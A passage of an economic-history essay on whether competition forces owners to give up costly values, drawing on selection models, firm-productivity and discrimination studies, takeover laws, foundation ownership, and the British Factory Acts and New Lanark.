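One owner then raises his output to 6,000 lb. The price drops to 12d., so he makes 12,000d. and his neighbour makes 8,000d. He has lost a quarter of his profit, but his neighbour has lost half. He need not be acting out of spite, since he might simply enjoy running a large mill. Suppose instead that he prefers a small mill and cuts his output to 2,000 lb. The price rises to 16d., and he again makes 12,000d., but his neighbour makes 24,000d. Either choice costs him 4,000d. a week, but he earns more than his neighbour if he expands and only half as much if he cuts back. If survival depends on keeping up with rivals, owners who want to grow too much are safer than owners who do not want to grow. The effect is weaker in a trade with hundreds of mills, where no single owner can change the price much.

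### Firms that outlive the profit-maximisers

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached a conclusion almost opposite to Friedman's. They assumed that a firm's earnings fluctuate at random, that the firm fails if its capital runs out, and that its owner decides how much money to take out and when. A profit-maximising owner tries to make the expected total of these withdrawals as large as possible, counting later money for less.

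The owner's best policy is to take out nothing until the firm's capital reaches a certain level, and then to take out everything above it. Extra capital earns less and less as the firm grows, so beyond that level he would rather have the money himself. But this policy caps the firm's reserve, and a long enough run of bad years will use up any capped reserve, however large. Given unlimited time, such a run is certain to come.

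A more cautious owner's firm may never fail. In the simplest case, the firm starts with capital *y* and earns *m* a year on average, and its owner withdraws a steady *w* a year. The variance of its yearly earnings, *s*, measures how much they fluctuate. If *m* is larger than *w*, the probability that the firm never fails is 1 − exp(−2(*m* − *w*)*y*/*s*). If *w* is equal to or larger than *m*, the firm is certain to fail eventually. The next table applies this formula to a spinner who starts with £10,000 and earns £2,000 in an average year, with a standard deviation of £4,000 (so *s* is 16 million).

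| Amount withdrawn each year | Chance that the mill never fails |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% |
| £500 | 85% |
| £1,000 | 71% |
| £1,500 | 46% |
| £2,000 | None |

The spinner can spend £1,000 a year on a hospital and still have a fairly good chance of never going bankrupt. He gains a lot by leaving some of his average earnings in the business, but he does not have to leave them all. Spending £1,000 more on wages each year would have the same effect on his chances, because it would lower *m* by as much as the hospital raises *w*.

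Dutta and Radner also had to explain why investors would fund a firm that does not maximise profit. Their answer was that some firms are more productive than others. The least productive firm that can raise money has to give its investors everything it can make, but a more productive firm can pay them the same return and still leave its owner a rent. If new profit-maximisers and new cautious firms keep appearing, each generation of profit-maximisers dies out while the cautious firms that never fail accumulate, until almost none of the surviving firms maximise profit.

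This result helps owners with costly values less than it seems. In the main example, the owner outlives the profit-maximisers by taking nothing for himself for as long as one of them would have survived. He succeeds by being thriftier than profit requires, which fits Marx's picture of the capitalist. In the simple case, the spinner's average earnings also stay at £2,000 for ever, whatever other mills do. If cheaper yarn from his rivals cut them to £1,000, an owner who spends £1,000 a year would be certain to fail. And a profit-maximising firm that is bound to fail eventually may still last for several centuries, long enough to drive many competitors out of business.

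Dutta and Radner held that Friedman would be right if anyone could copy the most productive firm immediately and as many times as they liked, because no investor would then accept less than that firm's full profit. Even a short delay in copying leaves some firms with a surplus. They also thought that an owner who kept too much money in his firm might provoke a takeover, unless legal fees, the loss of experienced managers or other costs to the buyers made it unprofitable.

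### Investors who save more

Owners of wealth compete even when they do not run firms, because their investments grow at different rates. In a model Blume and Easley published in 1992, each investor has a rule for how much of his wealth to save and a rule for dividing his savings among assets, each of which pays only if a particular event occurs. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, for example, an investor who divides his savings according to the true probabilities puts 60 per cent into assets that pay when it rains. If he also saves at least as large a fraction of his wealth as anyone else, and nobody else follows the same rule, he ends up with practically all the wealth.

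In later models, people plan their own spending instead of following these fixed rules. Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, assumed *complete markets*, in which people can insure against or bet on every possible event. Whether an investor survives then depends on how patient he is and how accurate his beliefs are, not on his attitude to risk. Among people with equally accurate beliefs, the most patient eventually own nearly everything.

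The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If some investors are foolishly optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that sensible investors buy less of it and spend more now. This choice is best for each sensible investor, but it means they save less than the optimists, who may gradually displace them from the market.

These models treat spending on a yacht the same as spending on a hospital, so they give no reason to expect selfish owners to win. A patient philanthropist does as well as an equally patient miser. An owner who cares about sick people in a hundred years as much as about sick people today may even be unusually patient. But to keep his share of the wealth, he has to put off spending for as long as his most patient rival does, and a miser can put it off forever.

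### A smaller share of a larger fortune

An invented example shows how much modest spending matters. Two owners each start with £1 million and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 3 per cent of his fortune each year on a cause he believes in, so his fortune grows by 7 per cent a year.

| Years | Fortune of the owner who gives | Fortune of the owner who does not | Giver's share of the two | Total given so far |
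|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £1m | £1m | 50% | Nothing |
| 25 | £5.4m | £10.8m | 33% | £1.9m |
| 50 | £29.5m | £117m | 20% | £12.2m |
| 100 | £868m | £13,781m | 6% | £371m |

After a century the giver has only about 6 per cent of the combined wealth, although his fortune has grown about 870-fold. His share falls much more slowly if he gives less. If he gave away 1 per cent a year instead of 3, he would still have 39 per cent after fifty years.

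Whether the giver should mind being poorer than the other owner depends on what he wants to buy and how his fortune is invested. The cost of building a school has little to do with how rich the other owner is, so the giver can still build more schools every year. But if they both want the same piece of land or the only newspaper in the city, the other owner can easily outbid him. The giver is also vulnerable if both fortunes are in spinning mills, because his rival's mills are now about sixteen times as large as his, and losing share can lead to ruin in a trade where size lowers costs. Losing share probably would not ruin him if he rented out houses instead.

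No economy could sustain 10 per cent returns on such fortunes for a hundred years, and lower returns change the example. At 3 per cent, the giver spends everything he earns and his fortune stops growing, while his rival's doubles about every 23 years. At 2 per cent, he uses up his capital and will eventually have almost nothing unless he gives less. An owner who spends part of what his wealth earns becomes less important relative to his rivals, but he gets poorer only if he spends more than it earns.

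Suppose, on the same figures, that an owner reinvests everything for 25 years and then gives £5.4 million to the cause at once. He has as much left as the owner who gave every year, and the cause has received nearly three times as much money. But the cause has had to wait for it. A school that opened in the first year would have been teaching children for 25 years by then, and some of those children might have gone on to support the cause themselves. If early gifts do enough good of this kind, waiting is a mistake even though the eventual gift is larger.

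### When competition rules a value out

Competition rules out a value completely only when several conditions hold at once. Acting on the value must raise an owner's costs by more than it saves him or earns him from customers. He must have no economic rent or outside money to cover the difference, and he must be unwilling to give up any of the return on his own capital. Newcomers must also be able to enter the trade easily, and they or his existing rivals must not share the value.

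Easy entry often brings about the other conditions. Newcomers compete away rents, and the more people who could open a mill, the more likely it is that one of them does not care when his workers go home. One such owner is enough if he can expand until he supplies the whole trade. He does not need to be greedier than the others, because he may come from a place where no mill has ever closed at six.

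Giving away profit does not by itself meet the first condition. Competition can therefore stop an owner from paying for a chapel only in trades such as spinning, where the money would otherwise have gone into a larger mill with lower running costs.

Values about wages and hours are more exposed to competition, but they can still last where outsiders cannot easily enter the trade. If all the mill owners in a remote valley want to close at six, they could do so as long as carting yarn in over the hills costs outside mills more than they save by working a longer day. A railway might force the owners to stay open later by making it cheaper to bring yarn in.

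## What studies of firms show

Iron-ore mines in northern Minnesota once had no serious foreign rivals because shipping ore from Brazil cost so much. For several decades, the mines produced about two tons per worker-hour. By 1980, Brazilian mines could deliver ore to the Great Lakes at about the same price. According to *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), which draws on a case study by the economist James Schmitz, strict work rules had given managers in Minnesota very little say over who did which job. New contracts relaxed the rules, the mines shed workers they did not need, and by 1985 output had doubled to four tons per worker-hour.

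Competition constrained the owners here, because the same mines stayed open and changed how they worked. The old rules suited the miners, and the owners had accepted the cost, willingly or not, as long as their customers could not buy elsewhere.

Syverson cites research showing that productivity in US retailing grew almost entirely because less efficient single-store firms closed and national chains opened more efficient stores in their place. A shopkeeper who disliked the chains' methods could keep using his own for as long as his shop stayed open.

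### How closely competition selects firms

Firms in the same trade differ widely in efficiency. If competition left owners no room at all, the less efficient firms would have closed. Syverson ranked American factories within narrowly defined industries by how much they produced from the same labour, equipment and materials. On average, a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produced 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th. Economists studying China and India found average ratios of more than five to one.

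Gaps of this size suggest large rents. Suppose two factories pay the same prices for their inputs and charge the same price for their output, and the weaker one just covers its costs. The stronger one then has costs of about 52 cents per dollar of sales, and its owner can use the other 48 cents as he likes.

Real owners have less than this to spend. Most of the data record a factory's sales in dollars, not in tons, so a factory that charges high prices looks productive even if it is not. Better workers and materials also count as productivity if nobody has measured their quality, and the owner probably has to pay more for both. He also can't count on staying ahead. A factory typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead from one year to the next, and at 70 per cent a year, about a sixth of the lead would remain after five years. More productive firms are also more likely to survive, and Syverson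 says this finding hardly varies by country, period or industry.

How inefficient a firm can be and still survive depends partly on its location. Ready-mixed concrete is much the same everywhere and expensive to transport, so a concrete plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Syverson found that in places with a lot of construction, where plants are close together, the least efficient plants were more efficient than the least efficient plants elsewhere, and efficiency varied less between plants. Efficient plants are unlikely to have caused the construction, because concrete is only a small part of what a building costs. Syverson's explanation is that inefficient plants are displaced, because they have to charge high prices and lose their customers when there is another plant nearby.

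But an owner needs profit to survive, and profit depends on demand as well as efficiency. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two by studying industries with data on both the quantities factories sold and the prices they charged. More efficient producers tended to charge less, so earlier studies that measured output by its value had mixed up the effects of efficiency and demand and understated both. Differences in demand were extremely important for survival, even though these factories made nearly identical products.

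An owner can more easily act on principles that cost money when his customers are reluctant to switch suppliers. Suppose a baker supplies a dozen cafés that have bought from his family for thirty years and would find it inconvenient to switch. He can pay his staff more than the bakery across town does, even if the cafés don't share his views on wages or know about them.

Imitation also takes time, which is why Dutta and Radner expected some firms to keep a surplus. In research that Syverson surveys, factories caught up with the best factory in their own country faster than with the best in the world, and those too far behind the world leader did not catch up with it.

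However, the owner of an old-fashioned mill may still care only about money. Installing a new machine interrupts production, and the owner loses more from the interruption when each pound of yarn earns a larger profit. A monopolist may therefore put off buying a machine that a firm with competitors would buy at once. Competition can also discourage investment, a possibility Marx did not allow for. Syverson mentions a result by the economist Xavier Vives that, under some conditions, stronger competition in a market of fixed size reduces a firm's incentive to become more efficient. One reason is that each firm sells less, so saving a penny a pound is worth less to it.

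### Employers who pay for a prejudice

Most values are hard to study because owners rarely record what their principles cost them. Prejudice in hiring is the best-measured exception, because it shows up in payrolls and Becker's theory predicts that it lowers employers' profits. Evidence about prejudice can partly stand in for evidence about more attractive values, such as generosity to workers, because a customer who cares only about the price of yarn is indifferent to both. But a generous wage may attract better workers, which would offset some of its cost, and prejudice has no similar benefit.

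Until the mid-1970s, regulations limited American banks' entry into new markets. The states gradually lifted these restrictions over the next 25 years. *The Division of Spoils* (Black and Strahan 2001) found that bank employees' average pay fell after their state deregulated. Men's wages fell by about 12 per cent and women's by only 3 per cent, narrowing the pay gap. The protected banks had apparently shared the extra profits they made from limited competition with their staff, and most of that share had gone to men.

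Competition therefore removed generous pay along with prejudiced pay. A banker who overpaid all his clerks because he liked them would have had to stop, just like one who overpaid only the men. The wage figures are averages for the whole industry, so we cannot tell from them how many bankers cut wages reluctantly and how many lost business to newcomers who had never paid so much. Pager (2016) also warned, in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, that relative wages depend on many other things, such as changes in the kinds of workers an industry employs.

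Black described another test, based on foreign trade, in *Competition and Discrimination* (1999). Imports can affect women's wages for reasons unrelated to prejudice, for instance if they compete mainly with goods that women make. She therefore compared industries that a few firms had dominated before the imports arrived with industries that had always been competitive and faced similar imports. In theory, competition had already removed discrimination from the second group, so any extra gain for women in the first would suggest that employers there had become less able to act on prejudice. Black and Elizabeth Brainerd found such a gain when they published the results in 2004.

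Bank deregulation also affected employers outside banking. Levine, Levkov and Rubinstein (2013), in *Bank deregulation and racial inequality in America*, found that deregulation raised Black workers' wages relative to white workers', because better banks made it easier for new firms to open and compete for labour. This seems to be more a case of new firms displacing established ones than of competition constraining existing owners, although some established employers may have raised their offers to keep their staff.

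Prejudice can reduce a firm's profits for years without putting it out of business. Pager cites a 2002 study of American factories by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, who found that factories with more women were more profitable, especially those with market power. But the factories with fewer women did not clearly grow more slowly or change owners more often over the following five years. Their owners may have used the extra profits from market power to pay for a preference for employing men.

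### Which firms closed

In *Competition and Gender Prejudice* (2010), Andrea Weber and Christine Zulehner used Austrian social security records, which link every private-sector worker to an employer, to follow 29,935 firms that opened between 1978 and 2003. The average firm had 11 employees. Weber and Zulehner compared each firm's share of women about a year after it opened with the average for its industry, and treated a low share as a sign of prejudice.

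The quarter of firms with the lowest shares of women closed about 18 months earlier than firms in the middle. This figure is rough, because 74 per cent of the firms have no definite closure on record. Firms with the most women lasted no longer than firms in the middle, so only a strong preference for men seems to have shortened a firm's life. The effect was larger among firms with at least ten employees, as one would expect if prejudice was the cause, because an unprejudiced employer with five workers can easily end up with four men by chance.

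A firm may also have few women for reasons other than prejudice. Austria restricted women's night work until 2002, for example, so a firm with a night shift might have employed mostly men whatever its owner thought. Andrea Weber and Zulehner tried to account for this by examining firms that had few women because employers in their region and industry were hiring few women at the time. These firms also seemed to close sooner, though the estimates were imprecise. If this is right, firms with an expensive workforce close sooner whatever the owner's reason for hiring it.

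The records do not include profits, so it is unclear why these firms failed. Becker would say that they paid men more than they needed to. Andrea Weber, in *Female Hires and the Success of Start-up Firms*, suggested instead that having both men and women in leading positions is itself an advantage for a new firm. If so, an owner who hired only men would be giving up an advantage he did not know about, and his choice would reflect a mistake as much as prejudice.

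The firms that started with very few women and survived later hired more of them. Andrea Weber and Zulehner describe these firms as submitting to the market. Competition may have constrained the employers, or it may have reshaped their views if they discovered that they had been wrong about women. Payroll records would look the same in either case. Part of the increase may also be due to chance, since a firm that happens to start with no women can only stay at zero or hire some.

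Prejudice persisted in Austria, though. Men working full time earned about 22 per cent more than women in 2003–05, or 12 per cent more after allowing for differences in education, experience and type of job, and the gap had been fairly stable for decades. In Andrea Weber and Zulehner's model, a gap persists even though the most prejudiced firms keep failing, because new employers keep arriving with the same prejudices and have not yet learned what those prejudices cost them.

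Pager measured discrimination more directly. In 2004, teams of three young men, one Black, one white and one Latino, applied in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses. The researchers matched the men for age, appearance and manner and gave them equivalent invented résumés. White applicants got a callback or a job offer in 31 per cent of cases, Latino applicants in 25 per cent and Black applicants in 15 per cent. Pager then found 139 of the businesses in a commercial database. By 2010, 36 per cent of the 33 employers that had discriminated against the Black applicant had gone out of business, compared with 17 per cent of the other 106.

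These percentages represent only about 12 closures among the employers who discriminated and 18 among the rest. The difference persisted when Pager controlled for business size, sales and industry. Most of the employers were in retail, and the six years included the 2008 financial crisis, which may have closed businesses that would otherwise have survived. One visit is also a crude test of whether an employer discriminates. The comparison group probably includes many employers who called nobody back and so had no chance to show a preference.

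Pager did not claim that discrimination caused the closures. Many employers say they hire on a gut feeling, and someone who picks staff that way may choose suppliers and premises that way too. In that case, the businesses would have failed because their owners had poor judgment in general. An owner who pays high wages on principle but is careful about everything else might do considerably better than these employers.

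### Managers with less to fear

Between 1985 and 1991, about thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. These laws eased the pressure on managers, who had less reason to fear that a buyer would dismiss them if profits were too low.

In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the effects of state laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law applied to companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so the economists could compare factories in the same place whose managers had different amounts of protection. Protected managers paid higher wages, especially to office staff. They closed fewer old factories but also built fewer new ones, and productivity and profits fell.

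These managers seem to have been building factories partly because they had to. If working under capitalism had taught them to want growth for its own sake, they would have kept building. Many economists had expected them to, since they could now expand at the shareholders' expense with less risk. This is evidence that capitalism constrained what the managers did rather than reshaping what they wanted. But they were spending other people's money, and an owner might feel differently about spending his own.

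In *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (2010), Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller found that laws protecting managers from hostile takeovers reduced profits only in industries with little competition. With less pressure from investors, managers in those industries had a quieter life, and wages and overheads rose. Companies in competitive industries showed no significant change.

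Giroud and Mueller measured competition by the share of an industry's sales that went to its largest firms. Andrea Weber and Zulehner rejected such measures for Austria because a few local firms may face many foreign rivals, as the Minnesota mines did after 1980. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry argued in 2018 that many companies already had other takeover defences, so the anti-takeover laws may have changed their managers' position less than assumed in these studies.

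### Owners who wrote down a purpose

Some founders try to protect their goals by leaving the company to an institution that will not sell it. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and left it his brewery. The foundation still controls Carlsberg, and another foundation controls the drug company Novo Nordisk.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen and three co-authors, compares Danish companies owned by foundations with other Danish companies. The foundations kept their companies longer than other owners did, and their companies replaced managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. Low debt probably helps a firm through bad years, as caution does in Dutta and Radner's model.

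The comparison is biased in favor of foundations, however, because few founders set one up to own a failing business. Jacobsen's brewery was already successful when he gave it away. A list of current owners also leaves out foundations whose companies failed. Thomsen and his co-authors could follow companies over time, which helps with the second problem but not much with the first. A better test would compare foundation-owned companies with others that were equally old, large and profitable when the foundation took over.

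The Carlsberg Foundation has also had to compromise. Its charter once required it to own more than half of the brewery's shares. In 2007 it relaxed this rule so that Carlsberg could raise more money by issuing shares, but it kept a majority of the votes. The next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle and divided it between them. The foundation continued to fund science, but it was unable or unwilling to let the brewery stay the size it was.

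A *benefit corporation*, a form of company that Maryland introduced in 2010, gives a purpose weaker protection. Its directors have to consider a public benefit as well as profit, but they still answer to shareholders. Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was not a benefit corporation when it first sold shares to the public in 2015, but it had B Corp status, a private certificate of social responsibility. The share price fell, and investors demanded lower costs. In 2017 the board replaced the chief executive, and the company decided to give up the certificate, which it could have kept only by becoming a benefit corporation.

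Investors who had bought Etsy's shares forced the change, not its buyers and sellers. A study that counted only closures would miss this case because Etsy survived, and a study of current certificate holders would miss it because Etsy no longer holds the certificate. Measuring how long declared purposes last would require following every company that adopted one, including those that later dropped it.

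### Markets and morals in the laboratory

Researchers can learn little from payrolls and closures about whether competition changes what people want. Armin Falk and Nora Szech studied this in *Morals and Markets* (2013) by offering students in Bonn a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them. The experimenters paid to keep the mice that students saved.

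Among students who decided alone, 46 per cent accepted €10 in exchange for a mouse's death. Others bargained with a buyer over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, compared with 76 per cent in a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers. A seller who refused to trade in the larger market might only have passed the sale to someone else, and a mill owner can make the same argument about the orders he would lose by closing at six.

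The sellers traded for several rounds, while the students who decided alone chose only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir tested whether this mattered in further experiments. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2023), they attributed the difference between the two groups to repetition rather than trading. People apparently give in more often when they face the same temptation ten times, whether or not they are in a market.

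Because a single experiment can mislead, Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues invited other researchers to design tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. For *Competition and Moral Behavior* (2023), they picked 45 of the 95 designs at random and assigned 18,123 people to them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each condition, the person under competition would behave worse about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Results varied considerably between designs, so the choice of experiment could make competition look harmful or harmless.

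The experiments are weak evidence about whether competition reshapes what people value, because an hour in an experiment is very different from thirty years in a mill, and nobody checked whether the participants behaved any differently at home. The takeover studies test this more closely, and in those studies managers relaxed when the pressure fell.

### How long a costly value lasts

Pager's figures give a rough estimate of how quickly competition removes owners whose values cost them money. About 7 per cent of the employers who discriminated closed each year, compared with 3 per cent of the others. If those rates continued, half of the discriminating employers would still be open after nine years, and about a tenth after thirty. A prejudiced shopkeeper of fifty would have a fair chance of staying in business until he retired. His chances might be better in years without a financial crisis.

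The trade changes even more slowly than this, because new shops keep opening. If 24 per cent of new owners discriminated, as 24 per cent of the employers in the database did in 2004, and each new shop replaced one that had closed, the proportion would eventually settle at about 12 per cent. Competition would halve the share of owners who discriminate, but could not eliminate them as long as some new owners discriminated. The same calculation would apply to owners who pay high wages on principle, if high wages shortened a firm's life by as much. High wages probably would not do so where they attract better workers.

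Costly practices lasted much longer where something kept rivals out. The Minnesota mines kept their work rules for decades, then gave up many of them within about five years after Brazilian ore arrived. Laws that made takeovers harder let managers with few competitors have a quiet life if they wanted one, but there is little evidence that the laws did the same for managers in competitive industries.

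The owners' value that has lasted longest in this research concerns how to spend profit. The Carlsberg Foundation has funded science since 1876 with money from a brewery that competes for customers like any other.

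## Whether owners can escape by limiting one another

A mill owner who wants to close at six can seldom keep his rivals out of the market, but he can ask them to close at six too. If they all do, none of them loses customers to a mill that stays open later, and he may be able to close at an hour he could not have kept alone.

Suppose two mills supply a valley (the figures are invented). If both run until half past eight, each owner makes £2,000 a year. If both close at six, they sell less yarn at a somewhat higher price and make £1,800 each. If only one closes early, its owner makes £1,200 and the other makes £2,400. Suppose also that an owner would give up £500 a year to avoid overworking people. The table adds £500 to his profit whenever his own mill closes early, then repeats the calculation with £700 for an owner who would give up that much.

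| Situation | Owner's profit | Worth to an owner who would give up £500 | Worth to an owner who would give up £700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mills close early | £1,800 | £2,300 | £2,500 |
| Only his mill closes early | £1,200 | £1,700 | £1,900 |
| Only his rival's mill closes early | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| Neither mill closes early | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Both owners would rather both mills closed early than both stayed open, and the worst outcome for both is to close early alone. But the owner who would give up £500 does better by staying open whatever his rival does. If the rival feels the same way, both mills run until half past eight, although both owners would prefer that both close at six. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise will not solve it, because each owner gains £100 by breaking his word. The owner who would give up £700 gains nothing by breaking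 his, so he will close early if he is confident that his rival will. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*.

On these figures, an owner who would give up less than £200 for shorter hours does not want a limit. One who would give up between £200 and £600 wants a limit but needs somebody to enforce it on both him and his rival. Between £600 and £800, he would keep an agreement that others kept, and above £800 he would close early even if he were the only one, for as long as he stayed in business. A real trade probably contains owners of all these kinds, and the ones who do not care about hours can spoil an agreement for everyone else.

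### The potters' petition and the Blackburn agreement

Marx supported his remark about the good or ill will of the individual capitalist with a footnote on the Staffordshire potteries. Twenty-six firms there, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, had petitioned the government about the children who worked in their trade. They deplored the harm but said they could not prevent it "by any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers", and they asked for a law. Marx found the petition in the Children's Employment Commission's *First Report of the Commissioners* (1863) and dated it to the beginning of that year. It is probably older, since the firms also asked for a commission of inquiry and Parliament appointed one in 1862.

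Henry Bruce, the minister who proposed a law for the potteries in 1864, said the firms' reason was that only some manufacturers would have consented to an agreement. His speech is recorded in Hansard's *Bill 55 second reading*. North Staffordshire had 180 earthenware and china factories, according to *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, a local history page that also covers the later inquiry. The 26 firms were therefore a small minority, even if some of them owned several factories. The magazine Once a Week described them in 1863 as the principal firms, but an agreement among them would still have left most of the district's factories free to undercut them.

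Marx took the memorial as proof that competition prevented these firms from voluntarily limiting children's hours. That is his interpretation, since the words he quoted do not mention competition. The firms said that an agreement could not end the evils of the district, without claiming that none of them could afford to send home the children it employed. Bruce told the House of Commons that children worked 11 or 12 hours a day under the best masters and up to 13 or 14 under the worst, so owners evidently had some choice.

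The owners' own workmen were also an obstacle. Adult potters, not the firms, employed many of the boys. Some of these men did little work early in the week and made up for it with very long days later, and the boys had to keep up with them. Bruce quoted commissioners who reported that manufacturers lamented the practice but feared a tumult and late orders if they tried to stop it. A law would therefore have strengthened owners against their workmen as well as against other owners.

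Bruce's bill divided the people who had asked for it. It would have let children work half the day from the age of eight and attend school for the rest. Several members of Parliament who spoke for the manufacturers wanted to ban work by children under ten instead. Charles Adderley, a Staffordshire member who supported the bill, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". Parliament extended the Factory Acts to the potteries that year.

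In a later edition, Marx added an example that he thought much more striking. The price of cotton had risen during a busy period, and the manufacturers of Blackburn in Lancashire agreed to shorten working hours in their mills until about the end of November 1871. The wealthier firms, which both spun and wove, used the drop in production to extend their business and made large profits at the expense of the small employers. The small employers then turned to their workers, urged them to campaign for a nine-hour day and promised money to support it.

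Marx gave no source for this and did not explain how the wealthier firms managed it. They may have cheated, but they did not need to, because an agreement about hours does not stop anyone from buying more looms, and a firm that spun its own yarn was probably better placed when yarn was scarce. The small employers wanted a limit that would outlast the agreement and bind the larger firms. They had no obvious objection to long hours as such.

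### What the Factory Acts changed

Parliament passed five laws on factory labour between 1802 and 1833 but, as Marx complained, voted no money to enforce them. The Act of 1833 created four inspectors for the whole country. It covered textile mills that used "Steam or Water or any other mechanical Power", as UK Parliament's *1833 Factories Act* puts it. Children from 9 to 13 could eventually work no more than eight hours a day, and young persons from 13 to 18 no more than twelve, at any time between 5:30 a.m. and 8:30 p.m.

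The commissioners who proposed these rules expected owners to employ two sets of children, one in the morning and one in the afternoon. But the Act did not fix when a particular child had to start or stop. An owner could put a boy to work for an hour, send him out, and bring him back later at another machine. An inspector who found the boy working at seven in the evening could not tell whether this was his eighth hour or his thirteenth. In 1844 the inspectors told the Home Secretary that they could not enforce the law under this system, which owners called *relays*.

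Some owners who had obeyed the Act also complained to Parliament about what Marx called "the immoral competition of their false brethren". They were in the second row of the table, closing early while their rivals stayed open. If an owner feels bound by an unenforced law and his rivals do not, he can be worse off than if there were no law.

The Act of 1844 required owners to count everybody's hours from the moment the first child or young person started work in the morning. The owner had to set his clock by a public clock, hang up a notice of the hours and give everybody their meals at the same time. Parliament also limited women to twelve hours a day. Most of the men could not work without the women and children, so the twelve-hour day became general in the mills covered by the Act.

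In 1847 Parliament cut the daily limit for women and young persons to ten hours, starting in May 1848, and many owners went back to relays. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, counted 114 who were using them in April 1849. They generally ran their mills for 13½ hours a day, which could produce about a third more yarn than a ten-hour mill with the same machinery. Horner brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, and the magistrates supported him in only one case.

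Many magistrates were mill owners themselves. At Stockport, an inspector had rejected a plan for relays from a cotton spinner named Eskrigge. Eskrigge later sat as one of four magistrates, three of them cotton spinners, in the trial of another spinner who was using the same plan. They acquitted the man, and Eskrigge then introduced the plan in his own mill. In February 1850 a higher court decided that relays went against the intention of the 1844 Act but that its wording did not forbid them.

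By then even some owners were complaining that one law held in Yorkshire and another in Lancashire. Parliament settled the matter in August 1850 by allowing women and young persons to work only between six in the morning and six in the evening, with an hour and a half for meals. Their weekday limit rose from ten hours to 10½, but an inspector could now check compliance by visiting the mill after six.

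### Whether the large mills wanted to hurt the small ones

The economist Marvel's *Factory Regulation* (1977) offered a less flattering explanation of why some owners supported the Act of 1833. As Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises, large mills mostly used steam, while smaller ones used water and relied more on children. Drought or flooding could stop a water mill, and its owner then wanted long hours to catch up. A strict law would therefore cost water mills considerably more than it would cost steam mills. Another economist, Clark Nardinelli, divided the owners along similar lines in 1985.

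If this is right, an owner's support for a law is weak evidence of his conscience. Some of the evidence fits. Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, describe Robert Hyde Greg, whose water-powered mill in Cheshire depended on child apprentices, as a leading opponent of regulation. William Kenworthy, who campaigned for shorter hours in the 1840s, belonged to a steam-powered firm in Blackburn. Country mills also struggled to find enough workers to run relays, so a law that allowed relays favoured town mills.

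But Holland Hoole, who ran a steam-powered mill in Manchester, opposed regulation as firmly as Greg did. The Act of 1833 was also hardly a defeat for Greg, whose accounts helped persuade the government's commissioners to reject a ten-hour day. Toms and Shepherd compared these accounts with his firm's private ledgers and found that Greg had chosen a single poor year at one mill, although his family had a much more profitable one at Bury. He had also claimed to write off part of the value of his machinery every year, which the ledgers do not show. So an owner who says that competition leaves him no room may be concealing a rent, meaning profit above what competition would allow.

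Steam owners may not have needed the help. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, the small mills and water mills treated children worst and were already dying out in 1833. Rivalry between steam and water mills does not explain the later petitioners either. Bruce said his bill was the first to apply the Factory Acts to trades that did not run on steam, water or machinery. The large potters could still have hoped the law would hurt small ones, but at Blackburn the small employers wanted a law to restrain the large ones.

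Marvel's explanation therefore probably accounts for some of the support in 1833 and much less of it afterwards. The owners' motives also mattered less to the children than they do to historians, because owners who pitied the children could sign the same petition as those who wanted to ruin a competitor.

### New Lanark

Robert Owen, who managed a cotton mill at New Lanark in Scotland from 1800, showed that one owner could improve conditions considerably without a law. He stopped taking in pauper children, refused to employ anyone under ten, and by 1816 had cut the working day to 10¾ hours, when many mills worked 13 or more. He also improved the workers' houses, sold them good food at low prices and opened a school. When an American embargo interrupted the supply of cotton, he stopped the machines for four months but kept paying wages, which by his own account cost the firm £7,000.

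The mill still made a lot of money, and the threat to Owen's reforms came more from his investors than from his customers. Owen claimed profits of about £160,000 for the four years to 1813, after paying 5 per cent on the capital, but his partners objected to spending so much on the school and the village. In 1813 they put the business up for auction, hoping to buy it without him. Owen had found new partners, including the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who agreed to take no more than 5 per cent a year, and they won the auction with a bid of £114,100.

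Owen's profits show that an owner could reform a mill and still prosper, but they don't show that the reforms caused his success. New Lanark had cheap water power, was one of the largest mills in Britain and sold fine yarn in a fast-growing trade, and Owen was an unusually good manager. He probably earned much more than he needed to stay in business and spent part of the excess on his workers, though he may have recovered some of that cost because rested workers spun better yarn.

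From 1815 Owen campaigned for a law to keep children under ten out of the mills and to limit everyone under 18 to 10½ hours a day. He should not have needed Parliament if his reforms at New Lanark paid for themselves, because competition should have spread them as it spread new machines. But thousands of people had visited New Lanark and few owners had copied it. Some may have thought it would not work without Owen. A school also takes years to benefit a mill, if it ever does, whereas the yarn from an extra hour's work is ready to sell the same evening.

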